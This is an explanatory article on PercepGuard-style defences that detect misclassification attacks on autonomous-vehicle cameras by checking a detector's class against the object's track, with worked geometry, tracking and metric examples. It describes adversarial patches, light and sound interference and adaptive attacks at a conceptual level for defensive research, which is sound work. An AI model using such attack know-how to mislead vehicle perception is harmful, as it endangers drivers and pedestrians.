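# Cross-checking object classes against tracks to detect misclassification attacks on autonomous vehicles

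## The perception pipeline and misclassification attacks

A misclassification attack on an autonomous vehicle manipulates what the vehicle's camera sees so that its software gives a real object the wrong class. In the usual example, a self-driving car is following another car on a highway when an attacker makes the follower's software label the car ahead "person". A person in the lane calls for hard braking, so the follower may stop in fast traffic with other vehicles close behind it. *That Person Moves Like A Car*, by Man, Muller and colleagues, uses this case to motivate a defence called PercepGuard. The attack changes little besides the label, so the rectangle that the software draws around the car is still wide and low and still moves as a car's would. A class–track check compares the class the software predicts for an object with the class its recorded movement suggests, and raises an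 alarm when the two disagree.

Other misclassifications can do similar damage. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024) describes a case in which the attacker relabels the vehicle ahead as a stop sign, which may cause an unnecessary stop or a collision with the vehicle behind. In another of its cases, the attacker relabels a stop sign as a speed limit sign, which can make the vehicle drive with too little caution.

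### From camera frame to track

A self-driving car's software runs in stages. Perception detects and tracks nearby objects, planning chooses a path and a speed, and control turns the plan into steering, acceleration and braking. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) point out in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey of 48 studies of attacks on perception, that each stage relies on the output of the one before it. There is little human oversight between the stages to catch mistakes. In *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025) make this central to their account of how one perception fault can grow into a failure of the whole vehicle.

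A camera frame goes first to the object detector, a neural network that finds objects in the image. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines the detector's output as a set of triples (b, c, s), where b is a bounding box around the object with centre (x, y), height h and width w, c is a class from a fixed list, and s is a confidence score between 0 and 1. YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a widely used family of detectors, computes all the triples in one pass. The original version divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid, and each cell is responsible for objects whose centre falls inside it. Each cell outputs two candidate boxes, a confidence score for each, and one set of probabilities over 20 classes, giving 98 candidate boxes per frame.

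The four box coordinates and the class probabilities are separate numbers in this output, so an attack can change the class from "car" to "person" while barely changing the box.

Several candidate boxes often land on the same object, so the software needs a measure of how far two boxes overlap. The standard one is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (area that both boxes share) / (area that the boxes cover together)

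Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 0 for boxes that do not overlap and 1 for identical boxes. If two boxes are each 100 pixels wide and 80 high, and one is 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share 80 × 80 = 6,400 pixels and together cover 9,600, so their IoU is 0.67. A clean-up step called non-maximum suppression discards boxes with low confidence, then any box that overlaps too much with a more confident one. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) set the confidence threshold at 0.3 and the IoU threshold at 0.4 in *AdROD*, a defence for object detectors, and describe these as common settings.

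Man and colleagues ran their experiments on YOLOv3, which is now several generations old. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer version that needs no separate clean-up step and takes 1.7 to 11.8 milliseconds per image on an NVIDIA T4 graphics processor, depending on model size. YOLO26 still outputs boxes, classes and confidences, which are all a class–track check needs from the detector.

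The detector processes each frame separately. A second program, the tracker, links detections of the same object across frames, and the resulting sequence of bounding boxes is the object's track. *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* (Bewley, Ge and colleagues, 2016) introduced a deliberately simple tracker called SORT. Man and colleagues modelled their method of linking YOLO's boxes on SORT. SORT describes each object by seven numbers: the two coordinates of the box's centre, the box's area, its aspect ratio, and the speeds at which the centre coordinates and the area change. It treats the aspect ratio as constant.

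For every new frame SORT first predicts where each known object should now be, on the assumption that it has kept its velocity in the image. It does this with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements. The filter keeps an estimate μ of the object's state and a matrix Σ that expresses how uncertain the estimate is. The prediction step is

μ′ = Aμ, Σ′ = AΣAᵀ + Q

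where A applies the constant-velocity rule and Q adds uncertainty for motion that the rule misses. SORT then computes the IoU between each predicted box and each new detection. The Hungarian algorithm, a method for solving assignment problems exactly, finds the best overall pairing, and SORT rejects any pair whose overlap falls below a minimum. Where a detection z matches a track, the filter corrects its prediction:

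K = Σ′Cᵀ(CΣ′Cᵀ + R)⁻¹, μ = μ′ + K(z − Cμ′), Σ = Σ′ − KCΣ′

C selects the quantities the detector measures, and R is the noise in those measurements. The gain K sets how far the estimate moves from the prediction towards the measurement. For a one-dimensional example, suppose the filter predicts a centre at x = 420 with variance 9, and the detector measures x = 426 with variance 3. The gain is 9 / (9 + 3) = 0.75, the new estimate is 420 + 0.75 × 6 = 424.5, and the variance falls to 2.25.

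A detection that matches no existing track starts a new one, which stays tentative until further detections confirm it. The tracker deletes a track that goes unmatched for too long. Bewley and colleagues deleted tracks after a single missed frame, which suits benchmarks better than real driving. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites a configuration with a longer wait, in which the tracker confirms an object after 0.2 seconds of steady detection and drops it after 2 seconds without detection. At 30 frames per second, those times are 6 and 60 frames.

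SORT is fast, at 260 updates per second on one processor core, but it often confuses identities when one object passes in front of another. A successor, *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric* (2017), adds a neural network that compares the appearance of objects to reduce such switches. For a class–track check the spareness of the original has an advantage. Neither its seven numbers nor its matching rule contains the class, so a false class leaves the track intact as long as the boxes stay where they were. (Some trackers do take the class into account, among them those in the open-source driving systems Apollo and Autoware.)

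Prediction software then extends each track into the next few seconds, and planning software decides how to respond. Both the class and the track matter here. To stop for a pedestrian who is about to cross, the vehicle's software must have registered both that the object is a pedestrian and that it is moving towards the road. Some errors never reach the planning software. In another survey, *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) note that Apollo smooths trajectories before it predicts from them, and may not predict the motion of an object that moves too slowly. Fooling a detector in the laboratory therefore does not establish that an attack can make a vehicle brake.

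### Four kinds of attack on perception

Misclassification is one of four kinds of attack that recur in this literature. Object creation makes the detector report an object that isn't there, and object removal makes it miss a real one. Tracker hijacking moves an object's track away from the real object. Jia and colleagues, who introduced tracker hijacking, found that it required an average of two to three consecutive frames of successful interference. A parked car could then appear to move into the lane, or the car ahead could appear to leave it. The false track could last up to two seconds after the interference ended.

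A misclassification attack leaves the real object in the output, with its bounding box roughly in place and its track still following it, so checking the class against the track suits this kind of attack. A removal attack leaves no class to check, and a hijacking attack makes the track itself false.

Attackers can cause a misclassification by changing the scene or by disturbing the camera. The best-known tool is the adversarial patch, a pattern computed to cause errors in a neural network. An attacker can print it as a sticker, show it on a screen on the back of a car, or project it onto a surface. Sometimes placing an ordinary picture of another object over the real one is enough. Researchers have also attacked the camera itself by shining light into the lens, disrupting the image stabiliser with sound, and interfering with the electronics using electromagnetic waves.

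Some of these methods are much more practical than others. Zhang and colleagues judge that sound and electromagnetic attacks need close range and precise alignment, and that background noise and shielding easily disrupt them. The pattern on a printed patch is fixed in advance, while distance, angle and light keep changing as both vehicles move. Attackers compensate, with some success, by computing patches that work across many simulated views.

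A wrong class in a single frame seldom matters, because the later stages are partly designed to absorb brief errors. For example, in the configuration that Jia and colleagues cite, an attacker who only hides an object from the detector must succeed in 60 consecutive frames before the tracker drops it. If success in each frame were independent, an attack that worked 98% of the time would achieve this in only about 30% of attempts. A false class has no such fixed threshold, since its effect depends on how the planning software treats a flickering label. Man and colleagues nevertheless assume that the attacker must maintain the false class for several consecutive frames to affect a driving decision. This helps the defender, because each additional frame also adds a box to the object's track, which provides more evidence against the false class.

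### What the attacker can and cannot do

Most of this work uses a similar threat model, or set of assumptions about the attacker. The attacker changes what the sensors receive but has not broken into the vehicle's computers. For cameras, Wu and colleagues likewise assume that the attacker can put patterns in the scene but cannot edit the digital image stream or alter every pixel at will. Man and colleagues also assume that the driving software, including the check, runs on hardware the attacker has not tampered with.

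Digital break-ins are out of scope because an attacker with access to the vehicle's internal network could rewrite the perception output or the driving decision directly, without needing to fool a neural network. Detecting such an intruder requires other security tools.

Within these limits, Man and colleagues assume a strong attacker who has full knowledge of the detector, including its internal parameters, can access the raw camera frames, and can disturb several sensors at once. The attacker's constraints are physical, since a patch can be only so large and so bright and has to sit on or near the target. Older work on adversarial examples instead required changes too small for a person to notice. That requirement matters little here, because nobody inspects the frames while the vehicle drives.

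The assumption that affects the results most is how much the attacker knows about the vehicle's check of classes against tracks. An attacker who does not know about the check tries only to change the class. An adaptive attacker knows about it, and in the strictest tests also knows its parameters, and looks for a manipulation that changes the class and makes the track fit the new class.

### Checking the output instead of the pixels

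Most earlier defences work on the image or on the detector. Some look for the patch and remove it. Local Gradient Smoothing, for example, suppresses regions where brightness or colour changes abruptly, as it does in many computed patches. Segment-And-Complete masks suspicious regions and was designed mainly for square, finely textured patches. Wu and colleagues evaded Local Gradient Smoothing with smooth textures, and Segment-And-Complete with realistic patches of irregular shape. Adversarial training adds attacked images to the detector's training data, so the detector learns to resist those attacks but may still fail on others. Defences that check a sensor's raw signal depend on that type of sensor.

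Khan and colleagues found in their survey that about three-quarters of the studies they reviewed either proposed no defence or proposed one for a specific attack.

A class–track check looks for the result of a misclassification attack rather than its method. Every successful attack attaches a false class to the box of a real object, whether the attacker uses a sticker, a projector or a burst of sound. The check uses only the class and the boxes, so a new way of disturbing the camera would not by itself require a new check.

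The argument is sound for new methods of reaching one goal, but it does not extend to other goals, such as removal. It also assumes that the boxes stay roughly accurate, which an adaptive attacker will try to change. Man and colleagues used patches in their demonstrations, so the support for applying the argument to camera interference comes mainly from reasoning rather than experiments.

A general defence can also vary the detector instead of checking its output. Wu and colleagues' system, AdROD, trains on unattacked images alone and generates a fresh set of slightly different detectors at run time, so that an attacker cannot tune a patch to any one of them. The extra computation slows detection. On a small onboard computer, one YOLO detector processed 66.9 frames per second, while a continuously running set of ten processed 5.4. Wu and colleagues therefore offer a second mode that starts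 the extra detectors only when a tracked object abruptly disappears.

### How to measure a check

The misclassification rate is the share of all targeted objects to which the attack gives the wrong class, before any check is applied. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacked objects that the check flags. In the calculation below, TPR covers only objects whose class the attack has changed. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unattacked objects that the check wrongly flags. Some papers instead report the true negative rate, which is 1 − FPR.

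The attack success rate (ASR) combines the first two. It is the share of all targeted objects that the detector misclassifies and the check fails to flag:

ASR = misclassification rate × (1 − TPR)

In one experiment by Man and colleagues, adaptive attackers used patches of 40 × 40 pixels in 416 × 416 images to try to make the detector label cars as persons. The misclassification rate was 80.49% and the check's true positive rate (TPR) was 90.33%, so the attack success rate (ASR) was 0.8049 × (1 − 0.9033) = 0.078, or 7.8%. Out of 1,000 targeted cars, the detector would label about 805 as persons, and the check would flag about 727 of those and miss the other 78.

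A low ASR can mislead in two ways. First, the attack may be weak. An attack that changes the class of only one object in twenty cannot have an ASR above 5%, even if the vehicle has no check. Second, the ASR does not account for false alarms. A check that flagged every object would reduce the ASR to zero but be useless on the road, so the ASR means little without the FPR.

Papers also measure attack success rate (ASR) differently. Wu and colleagues define it as the percentage of frames in which an attack succeeds, including frames in which the object vanishes or its box is badly placed. Man and colleagues count objects instead of frames, and only those misclassified without triggering an alarm, so the two sets of ASR figures are not comparable.

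## What a track reveals about an object's class

Checking an object's class against its track can work only if objects of different classes leave different tracks. The boxes in a track give four cues to the object's class: their shape, their size and how fast it changes, their position in the frame, and their movement across it.

### From metres to pixels

The pinhole model treats a camera as a single point through which light passes on its way to a flat image. An object twice as far away then appears half as tall. Take an object of height H and width W, at distance Z along the camera's line of sight and X metres to the side of that line. The height, width and sideways position of its box are

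h = f·H / Z, w = f·W / Z, x = f·X / Z

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels and x is now the distance of the box's centre from the middle of the image. Griffin and Corso (2021), in *Depth from Camera Motion and Object Detection*, obtain the width formula by projecting the object's left and right edges separately and subtracting one from the other.

A focal length of 1,000 pixels is realistic for a car's camera. For *Pedestrian Detection*, Dollár, Wojek and colleagues filmed Los Angeles traffic with a camera whose image was 480 pixels high and covered 27 degrees vertically. Its focal length was therefore f = 240 / tan(13.5°) ≈ 1,000 pixels.

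Suppose the ego vehicle has such a camera and drives along a straight road at 15 m/s (54 km/h). A car 1.5 m high and 1.8 m wide is 20 m ahead, moving at the same speed, so its box stays 75 pixels high and 90 wide in the middle of the image. A person 1.7 m tall stands 3 m to the right of the vehicle's path. In one second the distance to them falls from 40 m to 25 m, so their box grows from 42.5 to 68 pixels high and moves from 75 to 120 pixels right of centre. The table adds three other road users over the same second.

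| Object | Distance (m) | Box height (pixels) | Box width (pixels) | Offset from centre (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead, same speed | 20 → 20 | 75 → 75 | 90 → 90 | 0 → 0 |
| Person standing 3 m to the right | 40 → 25 | 42.5 → 68 | 17 → 28 | 75 → 120 |
| Person walking towards the road at 1.3 m/s | 40 → 25 | 42.5 → 68 | 17 → 28 | 75 → 68 |
| Parked car 3 m to the right | 40 → 25 | 37.5 → 60 | 45 → 72 | 75 → 120 |
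| Oncoming car at 15 m/s, 3.5 m to the left | 70 → 40 | 21 → 37.5 | 26 → 45 | −50 → −87.5 |

### Shape

Dividing width by height cancels the focal length and the distance, leaving w / h = W / H. The shape of a box therefore stays the same as the object approaches, however fast the object or the vehicle is moving, and can be measured from a single frame. The car in the example has a ratio of 1.2 from behind, and a car 4.5 m long has a ratio of 3 from the side. Dollár and colleagues found an average ratio of 0.41 for pedestrians in a dataset of 350,000 boxes, and the widths for people in the table assume that ratio. A pedestrian's width varied with arm position and the angle to the camera, while height at a given distance varied little.

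Cars and people have very different width-to-height ratios, so shape is the most useful cue against an attacker who changes only the label. Shape is less useful for classes with similar outlines. A cyclist seen from behind is nearly as narrow as a pedestrian, and a bus 2.5 m wide and 3 m high has a ratio of 0.83, which falls between those of a car and a pedestrian.

A box's shape is an unreliable guide to an object's class when something blocks the view, because detectors usually draw the box around the visible part of the object. If a van hides two-thirds of the width of the car ahead, the remaining box is 30 pixels wide and 75 high, which gives it a pedestrian's width-to-height ratio of 0.4. Blocked views can also make a pedestrian's box wider relative to its height. Dollár and colleagues found that obstacles mostly hide pedestrians from below, probably because most obstacles stand on the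 ground. A person visible only from the waist up has a ratio of about 0.8. The visible box can also change quickly from frame to frame while the person's full outline hardly changes.

Partial views are common. In the Los Angeles data, 70% of pedestrians were partly hidden in at least one frame and 19% in every frame. *BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) presents the American driving dataset on which Man and colleagues trained and tested their check. Its tracking portion contains 3.3 million boxes, and annotators marked about two-thirds of them as partly or fully hidden, including 65% of the boxes around cars. The edge of the frame cut off part of the object in 11% of car boxes and 4% of person boxes. A check that expected every car to be wide would therefore raise many false alarms in ordinary traffic.

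### Size and its rate of change

The height of one bounding box does not determine the height of the object. A box 75 pixels high fits both a 1.5 m car 20 m away and a 1.7 m person 22.7 m away.

If the road is flat, the bottom edge of an object's box can be used to find the object's real size. With the camera at height C above the road, the point where the object touches the ground appears f·C / Z pixels below the horizon, where f is the focal length in pixels and Z is the distance to the object. Dividing the box's height by that number gives H / C, the object's real height divided by the camera's known height, so the distance isn't needed. The same division works for width. For example, if the camera is 1.3 m up and the car ahead has a box 75 pixels high and 90 pixels wide, with its bottom edge 65 pixels below the horizon, the car is 75 × 1.3 / 65 = 1.5 m high and 90 × 1.3 / 65 = 1.8 m wide.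 Cars and people are similar in height, but a person is only about 0.7 m wide.

Some experimental evidence supports using the bottom edge. *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles* (2026) estimates how closely vehicles pass a bicycle, using only the boxes from a camera on the bicycle. In its model, the position of the bottom edge had 77% of the weight and the area of the box had 23%. The average error was 13 to 14 cm for passing distances between 0.88 and 2.41 m. These results are preliminary and come from flat roads. The weights would probably change on a road that slopes sideways.

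Hills and braking also distort the distance estimate. If the camera tips by one degree, everything in the image moves by about 17 pixels, and the car at 20 m may seem to be at 16 m. An obstacle causes a larger error when it hides the bottom of an object. The feet of the person at 25 m should appear 52 pixels below the horizon, but if a parked car hides the lower half of the body, the box ends only 18 pixels below the horizon, which corresponds to 72 m.

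The change in size over time carries different information. If the gap to an object closes at speed v, then

rate of change of h = h·v / Z

and dividing h by its rate of change gives Z / v, the time left until the camera reaches the object. The real size of the object has dropped out. *Event-Aided Time-to-Collision Estimation for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes this as the standard way to estimate time to collision with one ordinary camera: the method compares the image size of the car ahead in two successive frames. For the person at the roadside, the time left is 2.7 seconds at 40 m and 1.7 seconds at 25 m.

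The growth of an object's bounding box separates classes only indirectly, through how people behave in traffic. Drivers tend to match the speed of the car in front, so that car's box stays roughly the same size. People on a pavement cannot keep up with a car moving at 15 m/s, so their boxes grow as the car approaches.

The cue is also weak at long range, because growth in pixels per second falls with the square of the distance. A person 100 m away grows from 17 to 20 pixels in one second, and small errors in the detector's boxes could mask that change. A short track also weakens the cue. At 30 frames per second, five frames last about a sixth of a second. In that time, the ego vehicle covers 2.5 m and the person at 40 m grows by less than 3 pixels.

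### Position in the frame

A car in the same lane has a sideways distance X close to zero, so it appears near the middle of the image whether it is 10 m or 100 m away. Someone on the pavement appears further from the middle as the vehicle approaches. In an image 640 pixels wide, a person standing 3 m to the side reaches the edge at a distance of 9.4 m.

Man and colleagues looked for this pattern in BDD100K by plotting the centres of all boxes for cars and for pedestrians. Cars were concentrated in the middle of the frame and pedestrians on either side, more often on the right, since Americans drive on the right and the nearer pavement is on that side. The shaded maps have no percentages, so they show that the classes differ in position but not how many objects lie where the classes overlap.

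Pedestrians and cars probably overlap a lot in horizontal position. At 40 m, the person in the example is only 75 pixels from the middle of the image, and pedestrians crossing the road pass through the middle, while parked cars line the sides. Vertical position adds little. Dollár and colleagues found pedestrians in a narrow horizontal band across the image, but many other objects appear in the same band. When they ran a pedestrian detector at a permissive setting, about half of all its detections, correct and incorrect, fell there.

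Position also depends on how the camera is mounted. Turning it one degree to the side moves every object by 17 pixels. Raising it from 1.3 m to 2.5 m, as on a truck, moves the bottom edge of the car at 20 m from 65 to 125 pixels below the horizon. Man and colleagues assume a camera with a fixed place and direction, which is reasonable for a production vehicle. But Yu and colleagues gathered the BDD100K videos from tens of thousands of drivers, so the dataset's position statistics mix many mountings. Positions recorded by a single vehicle would probably vary less.

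Where people drive on the left, the pattern is reversed, with the nearer pavement on the left and oncoming cars passing on the right. Man and colleagues accept that it would be unwise to train the check on American data and use it in Britain. They expect a modest amount of further training to be enough to adapt it, but they did not test this. *nuScenes* (2019) describes a suitable dataset, recorded in the United States and in Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left.

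### Movement across the frame

On a straight road, a stationary object moves outwards from the middle of the image, and its offset grows at the same relative rate as its height. For the person at the roadside, both grow by a factor of 1.6 in one second. If the person walks towards the road at 1.3 m/s, the offset shrinks slightly, from 75 to 68 pixels, while the height still grows by a factor of 1.6. An oncoming car also moves outwards, but faster than a stationary object at the same distance, because both vehicles' speeds contribute.

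To examine this in real traffic, Man and colleagues selected the objects in BDD100K that first appeared near the middle of the frame and plotted where they were five frames later, which is one second at the tracking videos' labelling rate of 5 frames per second. Cars tended to stay in the middle. Pedestrians on the pavement tended to move to the right, and those crossing the road appeared on either side of the centre.

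A track can help distinguish a car ahead from a person at the roadside because geometry predicts that they move differently across the image. In a single frame, a distant pedestrian and a car in the same lane can both appear near the middle of the image, but a second later they have often moved apart. This takes longer for objects farther away because their sideways movement in the image falls with the square of the distance. A person 3 m to the side moves 45 pixels in one second from a starting distance of 40 m, but only 5 pixels from 100 m.

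All of this assumes that the camera points in a constant direction. In *MobileNeTTT*, a method for steering small robots by camera, Boretti, Bich and colleagues (2026) study the time until a camera passes an object. If the camera moves in a straight line at constant speed, this time equals the object's offset in the image divided by the offset's rate of change. They show that even a modest rotation of the camera can badly distort the result.

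When the ego vehicle turns, everything in the image moves by roughly f pixels per radian, regardless of distance. The person at 40 m initially drifts outwards at 28 pixels per second. A right-hand bend with a radius of about 530 m turns the ego vehicle by 1.6 degrees per second, which cancels that drift. For a moment the person stays at the same offset, as a car ahead would, although the box keeps growing. In a sharp turn at a junction, at 20 degrees per second, the whole scene moves across the image at about 350 pixels per second. Man and colleagues note that a person on the pavement, seen from a turning vehicle, can move through the image much as a crossing car does when the ego vehicle is waiting at a red light. In that case, only the shape of the box distinguishes the person from the car.

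### Motion relative to the camera

Growth and sideways movement share a more basic weakness, because the speed v in their formulas is the difference between the ego vehicle's speed and the object's. A track alone therefore does not determine either speed. The box of the car ahead keeps its size because both vehicles travel at 15 m/s. If the ego vehicle is stationary and a person stands 22.7 m in front of it, that person's box is also 75 pixels high, central and still. The two tracks differ only in box width, which is 90 pixels for the car and 31 for the person.

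Measuring the ego vehicle's speed removes much of this ambiguity. Griffin and Corso use the camera's own movement to find the distance of a stationary object. If the camera moves forward by d metres while the box grows from h₁ to h₂, the original distance was

Z = d / (1 − h₁ / h₂)

For the person at the roadside, this gives 15 / (1 − 42.5 / 68) = 40 m, which is correct. For the car ahead, h₁ equals h₂, so the denominator is zero and the formula gives an infinite distance. An object infinitely far away could not fill 75 pixels, so this one must be moving, at about 15 m/s, which is too fast for a pedestrian. This is why Man and colleagues give their track classifier the ego vehicle's speed as context data, and why other systems estimate the object's motion in three dimensions.

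Even a perfect measurement of every object's speed would leave some classes hard to separate, because vehicles often stand still or move slowly. In the nuScenes city data, moving cars averaged 6.6 m/s, bicycles 4 m/s and pedestrians 1.3 m/s, but these averages exclude anything slower than 0.5 m/s. *CAR* (2021) reports that 53.2% of vehicles in nuImages, a companion image dataset, were labelled as parked, 8.5% as stopped and 38.3% as moving, while 28.7% of pedestrians were labelled as standing. As the table shows, a parked car and a standing person at the same place by the road grow by the same factor and drift by the same number of pixels, so knowing the ego vehicle's speed does not help separate them.

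Slow traffic makes it even harder to tell pedestrians from vehicles by speed. In *A Pedestrian–Vehicle Interaction Benchmark and Annotation Framework for Unstructured Scenes*, Peng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the speeds of 457 pedestrians and 189 vehicles with fixed cameras above the street. At crossroads, many cars had speeds close to zero while they waited. In a busy shared street in Surat Thani, Thailand, the speed ranges of pedestrians and vehicles overlapped substantially. Camera motion can't explain this overlap because the cameras were fixed.

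The same problem appeared when Man and colleagues tested their check on the road with pictures of people displayed on the back of a truck. The classifier had the ego vehicle's speed but still missed two of the attacks. Both times, the two vehicles were moving at 2 miles per hour (0.9 m/s), a normal speed for a pedestrian. Man and colleagues consider such misses less serious because a human driver would have time to step in, but this argument does not apply to a vehicle without a driver.

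## Classifying the track and comparing the two labels

Every cue in a track fails in some traffic scene, and rules for combining the cues would be hard to write by hand. Man and colleagues contrast moving objects with traffic signs, for which an expert can state a firm rule, such as that a stop sign has eight sides. No such rule describes how a car moves, so PercepGuard uses a track classifier that learns from labelled examples which sequences of boxes go with which class.

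The track classifier computes a class c′ from an object's boxes b₁, …, b_N, using the same list of classes as the detector. The defense then compares c′ with the detector's class c. The track classifier never receives the image, so a patch can affect it only by changing the boxes.

### A network that summarises the boxes

Each box enters the track classifier as four numbers (x, y, h, w), scaled to between 0 and 1. Suppose the scaling divides x and w by the frame's width, and y and h by its height. The car 20 m ahead in the earlier example has a box 90 pixels wide and 75 high. In a 640 × 480 pixel frame, that box becomes roughly (0.50, 0.56, 0.16, 0.14).

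Tracks vary in length, which rules out a network with a fixed number of inputs. Man and colleagues chose a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a kind of recurrent network. It processes a sequence one item at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier items:

g_i = R(b_i, g_{i−1})

Here b_i is the newest box, g_{i−1} is the summary of all the boxes before it, and R is a function that uses the same parameters at every step. In PercepGuard the summary is a list of 50 numbers. A final layer turns it into one score per class, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The class with the highest probability is c′.

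Inside R, an LSTM keeps a memory m alongside the summary. In simplified form, it updates the two like this:

m_i = keep × m_{i−1} + add × new

g_i = out × tanh(m_i)

"New" is candidate content computed from the latest box and the previous summary, and tanh keeps it between −1 and 1. The factors "keep", "add" and "out" lie between 0 and 1, and the network recalculates them at every step, so some boxes can count more than others. For example, training might lead the network to give less weight to a box that suddenly narrows because something has passed in front of the object. With four inputs, 50 memory units and five classes, such a network has only about 11,000 parameters.

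*VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024), a later system by an overlapping team, also uses an LSTM. Its LSTM checks whether an object's parts, such as wheels or limbs, move consistently over time.

### The algorithm on a short track

PercepGuard runs while the vehicle drives. Each time the detector outputs a new box for a tracked object, the algorithm does the following:

1. It adds one to t, the number of boxes in the track so far.
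2. It updates the summary with the new box.
3. It computes the class c′ from the updated summary.
4. It raises an alarm if t has reached a set minimum, τ_F, and c′ differs from c.

The software stores only the network's latest state and the count, so the work per frame does not grow with the length of the track.

A toy version is small enough to run by hand. All its numbers are invented, and a single number replaces the 50-number summary. It uses only the box's width divided by its height, r, which is about 0.4 for a pedestrian and 1.2 for a car seen from behind. The update averages the new ratio with the old summary:

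g_i = 0.5 × g_{i−1} + 0.5 × r_i

An attacker has made the detector label the car ahead "person" throughout, and a passing van hides part of the car in the first two frames. The summary, g, starts at 0.8, halfway between the two classes. The final layer gives "car" a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−10(g − 0.8))) and "person" the rest. The minimum is five frames.

| Frame | Box, width × height (pixels) | Ratio r | Summary g | Probability of "car" | Class from track | Result |
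|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 × 75 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.12 | Person | Classes agree |
| 2 | 60 × 75 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.27 | Person | Classes agree |
| 3 | 90 × 75 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.82 | Car | Classes differ, too early for an alarm |
| 4 | 90 × 75 | 1.2 | 1.08 | 0.94 | Car | Classes differ, too early for an alarm |
| 5 | 90 × 75 | 1.2 | 1.14 | 0.97 | Car | Alarm |

In this case the minimum delays the alarm by two frames, but it can prevent a false alarm when there is no attack. If the detector had correctly labelled the same object "car", the classes would have differed in frames 1 and 2, and a check with no minimum would have raised an alarm.

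The delay affects only new tracks. If the attack begins after the vehicle has followed the car for ten seconds, the summary already indicates "car", and the check can raise an alarm in the first frame with the false label. But a detector sometimes mislabels an unattacked object for a single frame, and because one disagreement is enough for an alarm, this causes false alarms. Requiring several disagreements in a row would filter out these errors but delay every alarm.

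### Training data

For real traffic, Man and colleagues used the tracking portion of BDD100K, with 1,400 videos for training and 200 for testing. They kept five classes: bikes, buses, cars, pedestrians and trucks. They selected only about 5,000 of the roughly 130,000 tracked objects because the full set is so unevenly divided among classes. Their sample therefore probably has a different mix of classes from a real road, where cars dominate. If the track classifier makes more errors on some classes than on others, its overall error rate would change with the mix.

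A second dataset came from Carla, a driving simulator. A simulated car drove through residential areas and along highways, producing 1,000 videos of 200 seconds each. The classes (vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signs) were coarser. The simulator also supplied exact speeds, which Man and colleagues later used as context data.

Man and colleagues trained the network on tracks of varying length, which worked better than cutting all tracks to one length. Human annotators drew the training boxes, but the test boxes came from YOLOv3, since a vehicle on the road has no annotators. The test therefore includes the detector's errors in placing boxes. The tracking is less realistic, because they linked YOLO's boxes across frames by matching them by overlap to the annotators' boxes, which already had the correct identities. As a result, the test tracks probably contain few of the mix-ups between objects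 that a tracker would make without annotations.

### False alarms without an attack

The track classifier chose the right class for 95% of unattacked BDD100K tracks, which Man and colleagues report as a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%. The FPR was also about 5% when they replaced YOLOv3 with Faster R-CNN, a detector of a different design. This supports their claim that the check does not depend on a particular detector.

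Equating the FPR with the track classifier's errors assumes that the detector's class is correct. If the detector calls an unattacked truck a bus and the track classifier correctly outputs "truck", the check still raises an alarm. YOLOv3 scored 55.3 out of 100 on mean average precision, a standard measure of how well a detector finds and classifies objects, so its errors on unattacked objects could push the FPR on the road above 5%.

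On the Carla data, the FPR was 8%. Man and colleagues attribute the difference to YOLOv3, which was trained on real photographs and placed its boxes less accurately in simulated images. Cross-validation within the Carla data, which repeatedly trains on one part of the data and tests on the rest, gave 95% accuracy. Adding speeds to the boxes left the FPR at about 8%.

The track classifier did much worse on data from a setting it wasn't trained on. After training only on simulated tracks from Carla, it raised false alarms on 17% of the real tracks in BDD100K, so simulated tracks alone are a poor substitute for real ones. Man and colleagues suggest training on plentiful simulated data and then fine-tuning on a smaller set of real data, which is plausible.

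Other researchers have since obtained very different rates. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) ran the released track classifier on videos of people recorded to test person-following drones. They gave it the last ten boxes and counted any class other than "pedestrian" as an alarm. Across four trackers, the FPR ranged from 0% to 2.6% and averaged 0.7%. They attribute the low rate to their simple scenes, in which the software tracks a single object. The test was also easier because it involved only one class, which has a distinctive shape.

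At the other extreme, *Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* (Liu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) reports an FPR of 23.6% for PercepGuard on nuScenes. PercepGuard was one of five rival defences in the comparison, and researchers have less reason to tune a rival's system than their own. Still, the result is not far from the 17% that PercepGuard's designers found when they changed datasets. The 5% figure is best read as the rate for a track classifier trained and tested on the same kind of traffic, with similar cameras.

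Richer inputs may reduce false alarms. Man and colleagues also trained an LSTM on features from SCEME, an earlier defence that checks whether an object fits its surroundings within a single frame. This LSTM had 1,000 memory units and took 4,096 numbers per frame instead of four, and the FPR fell to 3%. Part of the improvement may have come from an easier task, because this version had no truck class to confuse with buses or cars. The features also come from the image, so the classifier is less independent of what the attacker changes.

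### Hard and soft comparison

PercepGuard's standard rule is a hard comparison, which checks only whether the two classes match and ignores how sure the track classifier is. Suppose the detector labels an object "bus" and the track classifier gives "truck" 45%, "bus" 40%, "car" 13% and the remaining classes 2% in total. A hard comparison raises an alarm, although the track fits a bus almost as well as a truck.

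A soft comparison raises an alarm if the track classifier assigns the detector's class a probability below a threshold. With a threshold of 10%, the bus passes. If an attacker had changed the label to "person", the probability would be 2% at most, which would trigger the alarm. But the soft comparison misses some attacks that the hard rule would catch, such as a car mislabelled "person" when the track classifier assigns 70% to "car" and 25% to "person".

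With five classes, setting the soft rule's threshold at 20% or less can only remove alarms from those the hard rule would raise, because a class with a probability below 20% cannot be the most likely one. A threshold above 50% can only add alarms, because a class that is not the most likely has a probability of at most 50%. Between those values, the soft rule can both add and remove alarms.

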